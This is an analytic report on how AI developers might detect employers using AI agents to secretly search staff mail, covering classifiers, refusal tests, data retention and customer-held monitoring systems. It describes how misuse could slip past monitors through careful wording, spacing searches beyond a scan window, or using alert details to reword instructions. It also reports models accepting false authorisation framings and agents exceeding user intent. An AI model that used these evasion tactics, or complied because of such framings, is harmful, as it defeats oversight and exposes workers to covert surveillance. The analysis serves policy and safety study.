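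Developers accept many false alarms when they think the danger is great enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at its launch in June, and they sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Those safeguards cover fields such as cybersecurity, where one successful misuse could do enormous damage. Anthropic has since been trying to reduce the interruptions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic seems unlikely to accept similar disruption to catch employers who snoop on staff.

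No developer is known to have published a classifier for employee surveillance. The blocking classifiers that Anthropic describes for Fable 5.2 cover cybersecurity and biology, and its general account of its safeguards gives spam and malware as examples. A developer might run a surveillance classifier without announcing it, since publishing the details would help people evade it. Without published details, outsiders have no error rates to examine, so the invented figures of 20% and 1% could be far too optimistic or too pessimistic.

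### Refusal by the model

Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. A refusal works equally well under ZDR because it depends only on the text the model receives, and it requires no log, reviewer or account ban. If the manager in version B asked for a list of union organisers and the model refused, the refusal would enforce the rule without anyone at the developer knowing.

Anthropic tests this before releasing a model. One kind of test uses single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measures how often the model avoids helping with the harm. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time through the API with no standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai with Anthropic's own instructions. It refused none of the harmless prompts in the API test. These rates combine all 16 areas, and Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 mostly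 because of questions about illegal drugs, so they are little evidence of how it handles surveillance.

A second kind of test has a category for "tracking and surveillance". Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including their goals and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user over several turns and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic runs these tests without the extra safeguards used in its live service.

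In June 2026 Anthropic substantially revised the surveillance scenarios, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored about the same as its predecessor or better in most categories. In one surveillance test it built a scheme for profiling people but refused to apply it to actual social media posts. Refusing at that point is sensible, but an employer with the scheme could apply it using a different model.

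Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, handled tracking and surveillance less well than Mythos 5 when used through the API. Anthropic charts the scores for this category but discusses only the direction of the change in the text. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model had also regressed in the category compared with Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, notes "some noticeable slippage" in the newest models on Anthropic's harmlessness measures generally. Thezvi isn't very worried, because most scores remain high and the models may often be right where the scoring rules mark them wrong.

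The Opus 5.5 result is the most relevant to ZDR because Opus 5.5 is not a Covered Model, so customers can use it under Legacy ZDR. In separate tests as an agent, also without the live safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

None of these results shows how a model would treat the example employer. The published test descriptions mention activists, dissidents and social media posts, but no employer searching staff mail. The consumer-site scores are less relevant than the API scores because the example employer writes its agent's standing instructions itself. An employer running version B has no reason to include the cautions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai.

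In the Fable and Mythos 5.1 tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Reviewers also found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and that it was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. These findings bear directly on version B, because "This is an authorised security investigation and all staff have received notice" is such a framing. In version A the same statement would be true, and a model that rejected it would obstruct an honest firm.

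Refusal is also weak as enforcement because it may have no further consequences. The manager can reword the request and try again. Unless a classifier also flags the attempts, the developer won't learn of them and can't tell a firm that tried ten phrasings before one worked from a firm that asked once.

### The example employer under ZDR

Suppose the example employer has Legacy ZDR and runs version B on Opus 5.5. The manager uses the careful wording from earlier, asking who discussed the attached document. The model complies, and no classifier flags the request. Anthropic is left with the firm's account details, its usage figures and that classifier result. It would hold the same information if the firm had run version A.

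A careless manager who asks for "the union organisers" is more likely to trigger a refusal or a flag. After a flag, Anthropic could keep that request, including the leaflet and any mail the agent had already retrieved, and a reviewer could see fairly quickly what the firm was doing. If the firm used OpenAI's models under ZDR instead, OpenAI would get at most a signal about the type of activity.

If a worker learns in June about a search made in March and writes to Anthropic, the company can check whether the account triggered a classifier in March and whether its usage jumped. It can read the request only if a classifier flagged it at the time. If none did, tightening the classifier in June wouldn't help, because the text is no longer available.

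Approval is the developer's only chance to ask questions before any of this happens. Both companies decide which customers get ZDR, and either could ask an applicant whether it plans to analyse staff communications and on what basis. An employer planning version B could lie, but the developer could then cite its false written statement if the truth came out later.

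## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and announced that it would keep every prompt and response for 30 days, even for customers with ZDR. If the example employer ran its agent on Fable 5, Anthropic would hold the manager's instruction, the leaflet and the retrieved mail for 30 days. On 1 September, after many customers objected, Anthropic said eligible ones could have ZDR on its newest models for the time being.

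### How the rule came about

Anthropic had been reconsidering ZDR since at least February. In an entry from that month in *Previous goals*, an archive of its published safety targets, the company warned that offering ZDR to every customer would "greatly hamper" the detection of misuse. It promised an internal report on the subject and finished it on 29 March. In May it announced a major project to change data retention for certain future models.

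The rule affected fewer customers than the reaction might suggest, because Anthropic already stored consumer chats and the traffic of business customers without zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier ZDR agreements. It did so only for the new models.

Customers with ZDR had to turn on retention to use Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who buy directly do this for one workspace (a separate area within a company's account) at a time. The example employer could therefore use Fable 5 for programming in one workspace and keep ZDR in another, where its mail-searching agent would run on an older model.

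### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Checking each request separately can't distinguish the 300th attempt from the first. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion, where the individual steps may look like ordinary technical work.

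OpenAI agrees with this diagnosis. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The two companies disagreed about whether the developer has to hold the text to connect the two conversations.

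Anthropic's second argument concerns stolen accounts. An intruder who obtains a customer's API key can use the model against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report on the risks of its models. The blogger finds this the more grounded of the two arguments, since any security team keeps logs for the same reason.

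The evidence for applying the rule to these models is thinner. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. WDBO notes one exception elsewhere in the report, a covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities. So nearly all the misuse Anthropic reported was on models where customers can still have ZDR. But Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and its extra safeguards may have kept attackers away. The rule makes sense as a precaution against rare but very damaging attacks, though it was never meant to cover the models on which most misuse happens. Searching through staff mail, for example, doesn't require the most capable model.

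### Who at Anthropic may read stored prompts

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, as it can under ZDR.

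Anthropic's first version of these terms limited access more strictly. The forum user lebovic shared it on Hacker News on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. In that version, Anthropic allowed access only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or a written request from the customer, and promised that reviewers' tools would prevent copying and downloading. The current page omits the word "serious", gives flagging as just one example of a reason for access, and doesn't mention copying.

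The difference in wording may just be tidier drafting, but it matters in version B. A secret search for union organisers easily counts as "potential harm", but a reviewer could reasonably doubt that it counts as "serious harm" in a policy written with cyberattacks in mind.

### The customers' objections

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. One worry was that a flag could let reviewers at a rival see customer data or company details, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles.

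Regulated firms had a more bureaucratic problem, which was probably harder to solve. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its customers and amend its contracts. Firms may show some information, such as drug safety reports, only to people they have cleared. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further, saying that storing the data violates the EU's data protection law. That seems too strong, because the law allows outside processors to store data under certain conditions. But a cautious legal department might well have refused anyway.

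Some firms also worried about court orders. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in The New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data.

In the discussion under lebovic's post, several programmers focused on Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases". One imagined Anthropic building an overbroad classifier for users in unsupported countries, which would flag anything containing Mandarin and so let the company keep it. Others replied that the rule covered only the new models and that Anthropic had promised not to train on the data. The objection about classifiers is a good one, and it also complicates enforcement of the surveillance rule. To catch version B, Anthropic would need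 the same power to decide what counts as suspicious and keep it, and a classifier for workplace surveillance would also flag a good deal of legitimate personnel work.

Customers of cloud providers had a similar complaint. TomAnthony, in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, quoted AWS's June notice that data would leave AWS's security boundary once a customer opted in. The terms have since changed, and the data now stays with AWS. For the example employer on Bedrock, the rule would put a month of staff mail in AWS's storage, where Anthropic's reviewers could not read it.

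### From the August warning to the September relief

In its risk report of 14 August, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Five days later, OpenAI instead reaffirmed ZDR for its most capable models and previewed its own system for spotting misuse across requests.

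The next day Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic would let customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage. The source said the change had been in preparation for months, so OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause, though it may have affected the timing.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* made this official on 1 September, after talks with more than 100 customers. The company still maintained that detection needs stored data, but it moved the storage to the customer. Until the replacement system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on the Fable models. Stripe's security chief praised the retention rule in June, and in September the payments company welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own AWS environment.

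Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers the temporary arrangement to eligible customers for "their own internal business applications". An employer that monitors its own staff, for example with an agent that searches their mail, fits this description, but a firm that sells monitoring software to other employers needs separately agreed terms. The arrangement now includes Fable 5.2.

The usage policy and the live classifiers still apply under the arrangement, which Anthropic can withdraw in response to misuse. Customers without the arrangement remain subject to the 30-day rule.

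### What a month of stored text allows

Stored text lets a developer link requests by account, which helps it detect an employer that splits its search into a separate request for each mailbox. If Anthropic has all the requests, it can see that one account searched 200 mailboxes in an afternoon and that the leaflet appears in the summaries.

It can also connect a search with what happened later. If the personnel department uses the same account to draft a dismissal letter two weeks after the ranking, and the letter names the person ranked first, the stored text contains strong evidence of what the ranking was for. This works only if the firm uses the same developer for both tasks.

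Grouping similar requests is useful too, because it can reveal hundreds of variations of one prompt or the same unusual instruction in several accounts.

A developer can also re-examine old traffic with a better classifier. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rate Claude's answers for outside vendors worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled logging of what they would have flagged. This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept, which it could not have done under ZDR. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no sign of worrying misuse in them.

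Workplace surveillance can last much longer than 30 days, though. If an employer runs the same search every Monday for a year, Anthropic can see at most five of those searches at a time, unless it has flagged the earlier ones or kept summaries of them.

Most stored text goes unread. In monitoring its own internal use of Claude, for example, Anthropic checks 0.2% of the exchanges in one large category. Automated filters then narrow the findings from all the monitors to about 50 cases a week for people to examine. Anthropic may check customers more or less thoroughly than this, but somebody still has to decide which accounts reviewers should examine.

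### Counting flags by account

The usual way to decide is to count flags. In the invented example from the previous section, the classifier flagged 20% of prohibited requests and 1% of innocent ones. Suppose Anthropic now looks at 50 requests from each account, and a reviewer opens the account if at least five are flagged. Suppose also that all 50 of a violator's requests are prohibited.

The violator can expect 10 flags and an honest customer half a flag. If each flag is independent of the others, like separate throws of a die, the chance of reaching five is

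P(at least 5 flags) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4,

where p is the chance that any one request gets a flag and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 50. For the violator (p = 0.2) this gives about 98%. For the honest customer (p = 0.01) it gives about 0.015%.

With one violator among 10,000 accounts, reviewers would open on average about 0.98 violating accounts and 1.5 innocent ones. About 40% of reviews would be right, even though the same poor classifier's flags on single requests were right 0.2% of the time. This is the strongest argument for retention and explains why Anthropic was willing to annoy its customers.

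(Strictly speaking, a developer could count flags without keeping any text, since Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR. Retention adds the ability to see whether the five flags mean anything.)

### Why honest investigators would fill the queue

The calculation assumes that every honest customer has the same 1% chance of a flag on each request. But a bakery chain that uses Claude to write menus will almost never trigger a surveillance classifier, whereas workplace harassment investigators, human resources consultancies and law firms preparing for employment tribunals constantly ask who wrote to whom. Their flags come from the nature of their work, so they don't even out over 50 requests, and more data only produces more of them.

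If 100 of the 10,000 accounts belong to such firms and the classifier flags 10% of their requests, the average flag rate for honest customers rises only from 1% to 1.09%. But each of these firms then has a 57% chance of a review, and the share of reviews that are correct falls from 40% to under 2%.

| Invented scenario | Chance that the violator gets a review | Honest accounts reviewed | Share of reviews that are right |
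|---|---|---|---|
| All honest accounts have a 1% flag rate | 98% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 100 honest accounts have a 10% flag rate | 98% | 58 | 1.7% |
| The same, but review starts at 10 flags | 56% | 2.5 | 18% |
| All honest accounts at 1%; the classifier flags every request from one violator in five and none from the others | 20% | 1.5 | 12% |

Raising the threshold to 10 flags spares most of the investigators but misses nearly half of the violators. A better remedy is to compare each firm with others in the same trade, or to record that a customer is an investigations firm and has explained its activity. That takes effort and gives a dishonest firm a way to disguise its violations, but it seems unavoidable.

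The last row of the table concerns violators. If an employer sends the same carefully worded instruction every week and the classifier misses it once, the classifier will probably miss it every time, so each repeat doesn't add a new 20% chance of detection.

Agents make the problem worse because their software resends the whole conversation at every step. A single search may take 50 requests, so one unlucky phrase in the manager's instruction could produce 50 flags for the honest firm in version A. If Anthropic counted each search once, a weekly search would have only four or five chances of being flagged in 30 days. At 20% each, that means about one flag, far below the threshold.

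Large customers are also more likely to reach five flags in a block by chance. The example employer normally sends 5,000 requests a day, or 3,000 blocks of 50 in a month. Even if it is honest and its flags are independent, it has about a 35% chance of reaching five flags in at least one of those blocks. Counting flags over a whole day avoids this problem but hides the violation, because a secret search of 50 requests would add only about 10 flags to a normal day's 50 or so false ones, which already vary by about seven.

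Account-level detection can still be useful, but the 40% figure is close to a ceiling for a classifier this weak. A person or another AI model would have to read the flagged text before Anthropic could fairly accuse anyone.

### Clio and the search for patterns

A classifier finds only what its makers thought to look for. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a more open-ended system, also called Clio, that shows how people use Claude without anyone having to read millions of conversations. The researchers compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

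Clio works in stages, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, sets out:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything that identifies a person.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and Clio produces a summary for each one.
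3. Clio removes clusters that contain too few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or too few users.
4. Another AI model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains names, places or other direct identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).

The original Clio system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that analysts can browse them. The Clio paper reports the most common uses of Claude on the free and Pro plans of claude.ai and compares speakers of different languages. The example employer uses the API, so its requests wouldn't have appeared in those results.

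If Anthropic ran Clio on business traffic, the minimum group size would probably hide a single employer. Suppose version B is the only case of its kind and produces 500 conversations. That meets the 50-conversation minimum, but all 500 come from one customer, so Clio should remove the cluster for having too few users. Clio might keep the cluster if the firm's software gives each manager a separate user identity and Clio counts those identities. Even then, a summary that named the firm should get a low privacy grade.

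If many employers run similar searches, the cluster remains, with a summary such as "finding out which employees discussed a document". Anthropic would learn roughly how often customers run these searches, but not which customers run them. The cluster would also mix version A with version B, since their descriptions would be nearly identical.

That would still be useful, because the calculations above depend heavily on how common violations are, which nobody outside the companies knows. Clio could at least show how common the ambiguous searches are, but only with a large sample. If one conversation in 10,000 is such a search, a sample of 100,000 contains about 10, which is too few, so Clio deletes the cluster. A sample of a million contains about 100, which is enough for Clio to keep the cluster if the searches come from enough users and are grouped together.

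To act against a particular employer, Anthropic has to give up the anonymity that Clio was designed to protect. Nothing technical prevents this. The company already summarizes individual interactions in a way that resembles Clio's first step, but without the minimum group size. Anthropic's current safety roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks across many users and interactions with little or no human involvement. The first version will cover only some of Anthropic's products and will look for cyberattacks.

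### What Anthropic looks for

Stored text could reveal a great deal about how employers treat their staff, but Anthropic hasn't said that it looks for this. In explaining the rule, it mentions jailbreaks, espionage and extortion. For the replacement system, it names attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen credentials. It has also mentioned fraud as a typical form of abuse. None of these statements mentions employee monitoring, though the lists begin with words such as "including" and so don't rule out other uses.

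Anthropic could probably use the data to enforce a rule against surveillance. In June it promised not to use the data for any "non-safety-related purpose", and this kind of enforcement seems to fall within safety work. A customer might object that it accepted retention to stop cyberattacks, not to have its personnel department audited. The help page doesn't settle the disagreement because it says only that retention supports the company's "safety work".

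The search for stolen accounts might catch version B by accident, because the example employer's agent reads through mailboxes and works out who writes to whom. An intruder with a stolen key might well have an agent do the same in order to blackmail a company or impersonate its staff. If a system flagged the employer's agent as a possible break-in, the natural next step would be to alert the customer. The security department would confirm that the mailbox search was its own, and Anthropic would have good reason to close the case, since it was checking only for an intruder.

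### The example employer on Fable 5.2

If the example employer runs version B on Fable 5.2, buys directly from Anthropic and has no special arrangement, Anthropic holds the leaflet, the instruction, the messages and the ranking for 30 days. A reviewer who opened them would see that the firm was trying to find out who wrote a complaint about pay. In version A, the reviewer would see a stolen customer list instead. The reviewer couldn't tell whether anyone had consented, but the text would be enough to justify a letter asking for the monitoring notice, which a count of flags alone would not.

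The difficulty is getting a reviewer to open them, because the manager's careful wording triggers no classifier and the search is a tiny part of the firm's traffic.

A worker who learned that the agent had searched her mail could give Anthropic a reason to review the retained text, which would still exist if she wrote within 30 days of the search. Under the June terms, her complaint alone wouldn't have allowed anyone to read it, because access required a flag or a written request from the customer, her employer. The current wording leaves room for other grounds, but it's unclear whether they include a complaint from someone whose mail the agent has read.

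## Monitoring logs the customer holds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps control of the text. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) to eligible customers in a public beta on 23 November 2026. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, when a few early customers were testing it. Either system could in principle connect the example employer's searches of 200 mailboxes. But in version B the violator is the employer, which would also hold the logs and receive the alert.

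### How EFS handles a request

A customer sets up EFS for a workspace and supplies storage in its own cloud account. If the example employer did this, the manager's search would go through these steps:

1. The employer's software sends the request to Claude as usual. The live safeguards and the usage policy still apply, as Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) points out.
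2. The system writes an encrypted record to the employer's storage, which may include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Anthropic calls this "Sealed Safety Data". Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.
3. Monitoring software scans the stored records and looks for patterns across them.
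4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case for the employer's security team. The team can collect it from cloud storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts.
5. The team reviews the flagged exchanges and reports back to Anthropic. The time allowed is seven calendar days, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

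The employer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log for this storage. The monitoring software can read the records, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't. Exame reports, citing the product's documentation, that the employer's own staff can't read them directly either. Presumably Anthropic adds a layer of protection that the employer's key doesn't remove.

This complicates the review in step 5. A Safety Case contains harm categories, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses, so the security team probably has to look up those IDs in the firm's own logs. If the firm had set its software to keep no record of version B, the ID would match nothing in those logs, and the firm would be unable to read the only copy of the search.

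It is also unclear how much traffic the software considers at once. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. In September Anthropic described a "rolling window" without giving its length. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) observes that the length matters because an attacker could hide by spacing activity out. An employer that repeats its search every Monday could avoid detection in the same way without intending to, because if the window is shorter than a week, no scan will cover two of those searches.

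EFS closes some of the gaps in Legacy ZDR. It blocks new batch jobs, which would otherwise leave a copy of the staff mail in the batch service, and it blocks agents that Anthropic hosts. If the employer uses its own encryption key, Anthropic also turns off structured outputs for Covered Models, so a revealing field name such as "union_sympathy" would no longer be stored in Anthropic's cache. EFS doesn't cover uploaded files or data from code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so a careless employer could still leave part of its mail archive with Anthropic.

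Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options, so an employer could apparently leave its data on Anthropic's servers and switch off only the human review. Anthropic would then hold the leaflet from version B, but its staff would have agreed not to look at it.

The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the versions of Claude on AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the safeguards, AWS still lists customer-owned storage as planned and gives eligible customers ZDR until 31 December 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud providers for the storage.

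### What Anthropic learns and when it can act

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only alerts sent to the customer, and Help Net Security took this to mean that nobody at Anthropic would read them. Turow gave a fuller account in November. According to Metz, Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata" without the underlying text.

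Anthropic therefore knows at least that a particular account triggered an alert, and it should also have the customer's report on the case. This is more than it gets under Legacy ZDR, because an EFS alert can reflect a pattern across many requests, while each check result it keeps under Legacy ZDR covers a single request.

Anthropic can probably impose a sanction on this basis. Its usage policy lets it act when it suspects a violation, and EFS customers remain bound by that policy. The tone of the September announcement suggested otherwise, since it promised that flags would go to customers "and their people take it from there". Neither the announcement nor the reports on the beta explain what happens when a customer misses the deadline or sends an unconvincing answer.

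Anthropic also doesn't say whether it can keep flagged text under EFS. It describes EFS as a form of ZDR, and even under ZDR it reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years. If that exception covers EFS, a manager who typed "find the union organisers" and triggered a live classifier could leave that request on Anthropic's servers. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy. Anthropic's staff might still not be allowed to read the request, since EFS also switches off review by staff.

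### How OpenAI's system divides the information

OpenAI planned two ways of storing the text for PSP. In ZDR deployments, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of those keys.

With either option, automated systems examine related interactions together. OpenAI's examples are people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. When the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity.

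OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about what it may do next. It can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, even though its staff can't read the text behind it. The customer can investigate using its own records and may choose to share material with OpenAI to appeal or explain legitimate activity.

A PSP alert might also give OpenAI grounds to withdraw a customer's ZDR under its Safety Retention power, though probably not if the alert concerns employee surveillance.

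The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had explained little about how the system would work, including how it would handle false positives. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced either, though it may have extended the test privately.

Metz reports that OpenAI is alpha testing "private inference", which would conceal prompts and responses from the company even while its technology processes them. Under ordinary ZDR, the developer's machines can still examine a request as it passes through. With private inference, any safety check would presumably have to run inside the same sealed environment as the model, and OpenAI would depend entirely on whatever signal the check sent out.

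| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's cloud storage, if it chooses that option | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with categories, status and transcript IDs | The full alert |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring metadata | Category and severity |
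| Who can read the text | Monitoring software; the customer from its own logs, if it keeps any | Automated systems; the customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it |
| Who can impose a sanction | Anthropic, under its usage policy; the customer against its own users | OpenAI, on the basis of the signal; the customer against its own users |
| How the customer can object | By reporting on the Safety Case; by the ordinary appeal after a ban | By appealing, with shared material if it wishes |
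| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta since 23 November | Preview; no announced rollout |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS has since brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's arrangement, at least for customers who use all of EFS.

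### Detection is easier than verification

Gogia had few doubts that such a system could detect misuse. He told CBINEWS that security companies have worked with indirect indicators for a generation, and that the difficulty is verifying what an alert means. He also pointed out that software can't recognise behaviour over time unless it retains some information, so ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer.

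For many kinds of misuse, the customer is the right one to monitor the logs. If an intruder steals the example employer's API key, the firm knows which of its machines should be using that key and has good reason to stop the intruder. The same is true of an employee who uses the company's account to plan a fraud. If an agent breaks into an internal database that nobody asked it to open, the firm will want to know quickly. Anthropic designed EFS with these cases in mind. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

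Banks also want the reviewers to be people they have cleared to read confidential material. Eight members of a security group for large financial firms worked with Anthropic on the conditions under which a person could look at the data. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner thinks designs like OpenAI's could make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, depending on the details.

All of this relies on the customer answering honestly. Suppose, for example, a system sends 100 alerts and 40 are correct, about the best rate in the earlier calculation for flags counted by account.

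If the suspect is a rogue employee, the security team wants to find the truth. Suppose it reviews 100 alerts, of which 40 are real, and judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. It dismisses 54 of the 60 false alarms, but also four of the real cases. Only about 7% of the 58 dismissed alerts were real, so the developer can close those cases with some confidence.

If the employer itself is the suspect, it will probably dismiss an alert whether or not the alert is right. For example, if the developer asks about 100 alerts, 40 of which are real, and the employer calls them all false alarms, the developer learns nothing from the answers.

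A developer could use an alert's category to decide how to treat the customer's answer. The answer is usually useful when the alert is about stolen credentials, because the customer is the likely victim. It is much less useful when the alert is about surveillance of the customer's own staff, so the developer could, for example, ask for documents instead of accepting an explanation. The developer would first need to add an alert category for surveillance.

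### Whether surveillance would trigger an alert

Anthropic's September list of misuse left out employee surveillance, and later accounts of EFS haven't added it. Turow mentioned signs of sophisticated attacks, and the November reports describe agents that go beyond what their users intended. OpenAI's examples in the preview mostly involve people trying to get around safeguards.

Safety Cases contain harm categories, and Anthropic may have more categories than it has announced. But it describes the target as "serious misuse" and justifies the whole system by the dangers of its most capable models, so employee surveillance is unlikely to be one of the categories.

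Version B will therefore most likely produce no alert. The agent collects messages, ranks the staff and finishes, and the sealed records stay in the employer's storage until they expire.

The search for stolen keys could still flag the agent by mistake, just as it could if Anthropic stored the text. Under EFS, the employer's security department would receive the alert and could truthfully report that nobody had stolen anything.

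Version A has the same weakness, even though the firm is honest. The firm would spend part of its seven days confirming that the investigation was its own. Most security teams would accept this minor nuisance to catch a real intruder.

### When the alert goes to the violator

Even if Anthropic added a category for surveillance of employees and the monitoring software detected version B, the Safety Case would go to the employer's security team, which is the manager's own department.

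Anthropic observes that companies have long monitored staff for "insider risk" (leaks, theft and sabotage by employees) and that they wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. The people who handle insider risk are often the people who would search staff mail, and they are also an obvious choice to receive alerts about suspicious AI use.

If the manager was acting alone, the firm would be the victim of a rogue user, as the designers expected, and the alert might still work. A colleague could see the alert, ask what the search was for and stop it. A sensible company would send surveillance alerts to its legal or compliance department so that the suspect couldn't dismiss them himself.

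But in version B the firm's leadership wants the search, so the security team can truthfully report that the firm authorised the investigation. An honest team in version A would report the same thing. In both cases, Anthropic would have the category, the metadata and the same explanation.

The alert could also help the employer avoid triggering another. Because a Safety Case gives the IDs of the flagged transcripts, an employer with its own logs could compare the searches that triggered the alert with those that didn't. It could then reword the instruction or spread the searches over more days. An EFS customer learns every time a classifier flags it, while an employer under ordinary ZDR might never find out.

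One remedy would be to send alerts of this kind only to the developer at first. That would stop the warning, but the developer couldn't investigate the alert. It would also go against what customers were promised. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement praised EFS for leaving it in control of what happens after an alert.

Another remedy would be a more informative signal. The monitoring software can read the whole exchange, including the leaflet, so it could answer a narrow question such as "Did the user choose targets because of union activity?" and pass on only the answer. This would help against a careless manager, but careful wording would be as ambiguous to the software as to any other reader. The obstacle is more commercial than technical, because OpenAI promises a "narrowly defined signal" and each extra detail would reveal a little more of what the customer paid to keep private.

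### Deleting and withholding the logs

The Stack reported in September that customers would keep the data under their own retention policies. By November the rule was stricter. According to Metz, customers who use the Fable and Mythos models must keep prompts and responses for 30 days, even though they own the storage. An employer can probably keep the records longer but not delete embarrassing ones sooner.

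Anthropic can check part of this automatically. Its API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from any organisation whose retention settings don't meet the requirement. But this checks only the settings, and a firm could in principle turn retention on and delete records afterwards. Anthropic hasn't publicly described how it would detect this. Monitoring software could presumably report a gap in the expected month of records, but a badly configured storage account can also cause a gap.

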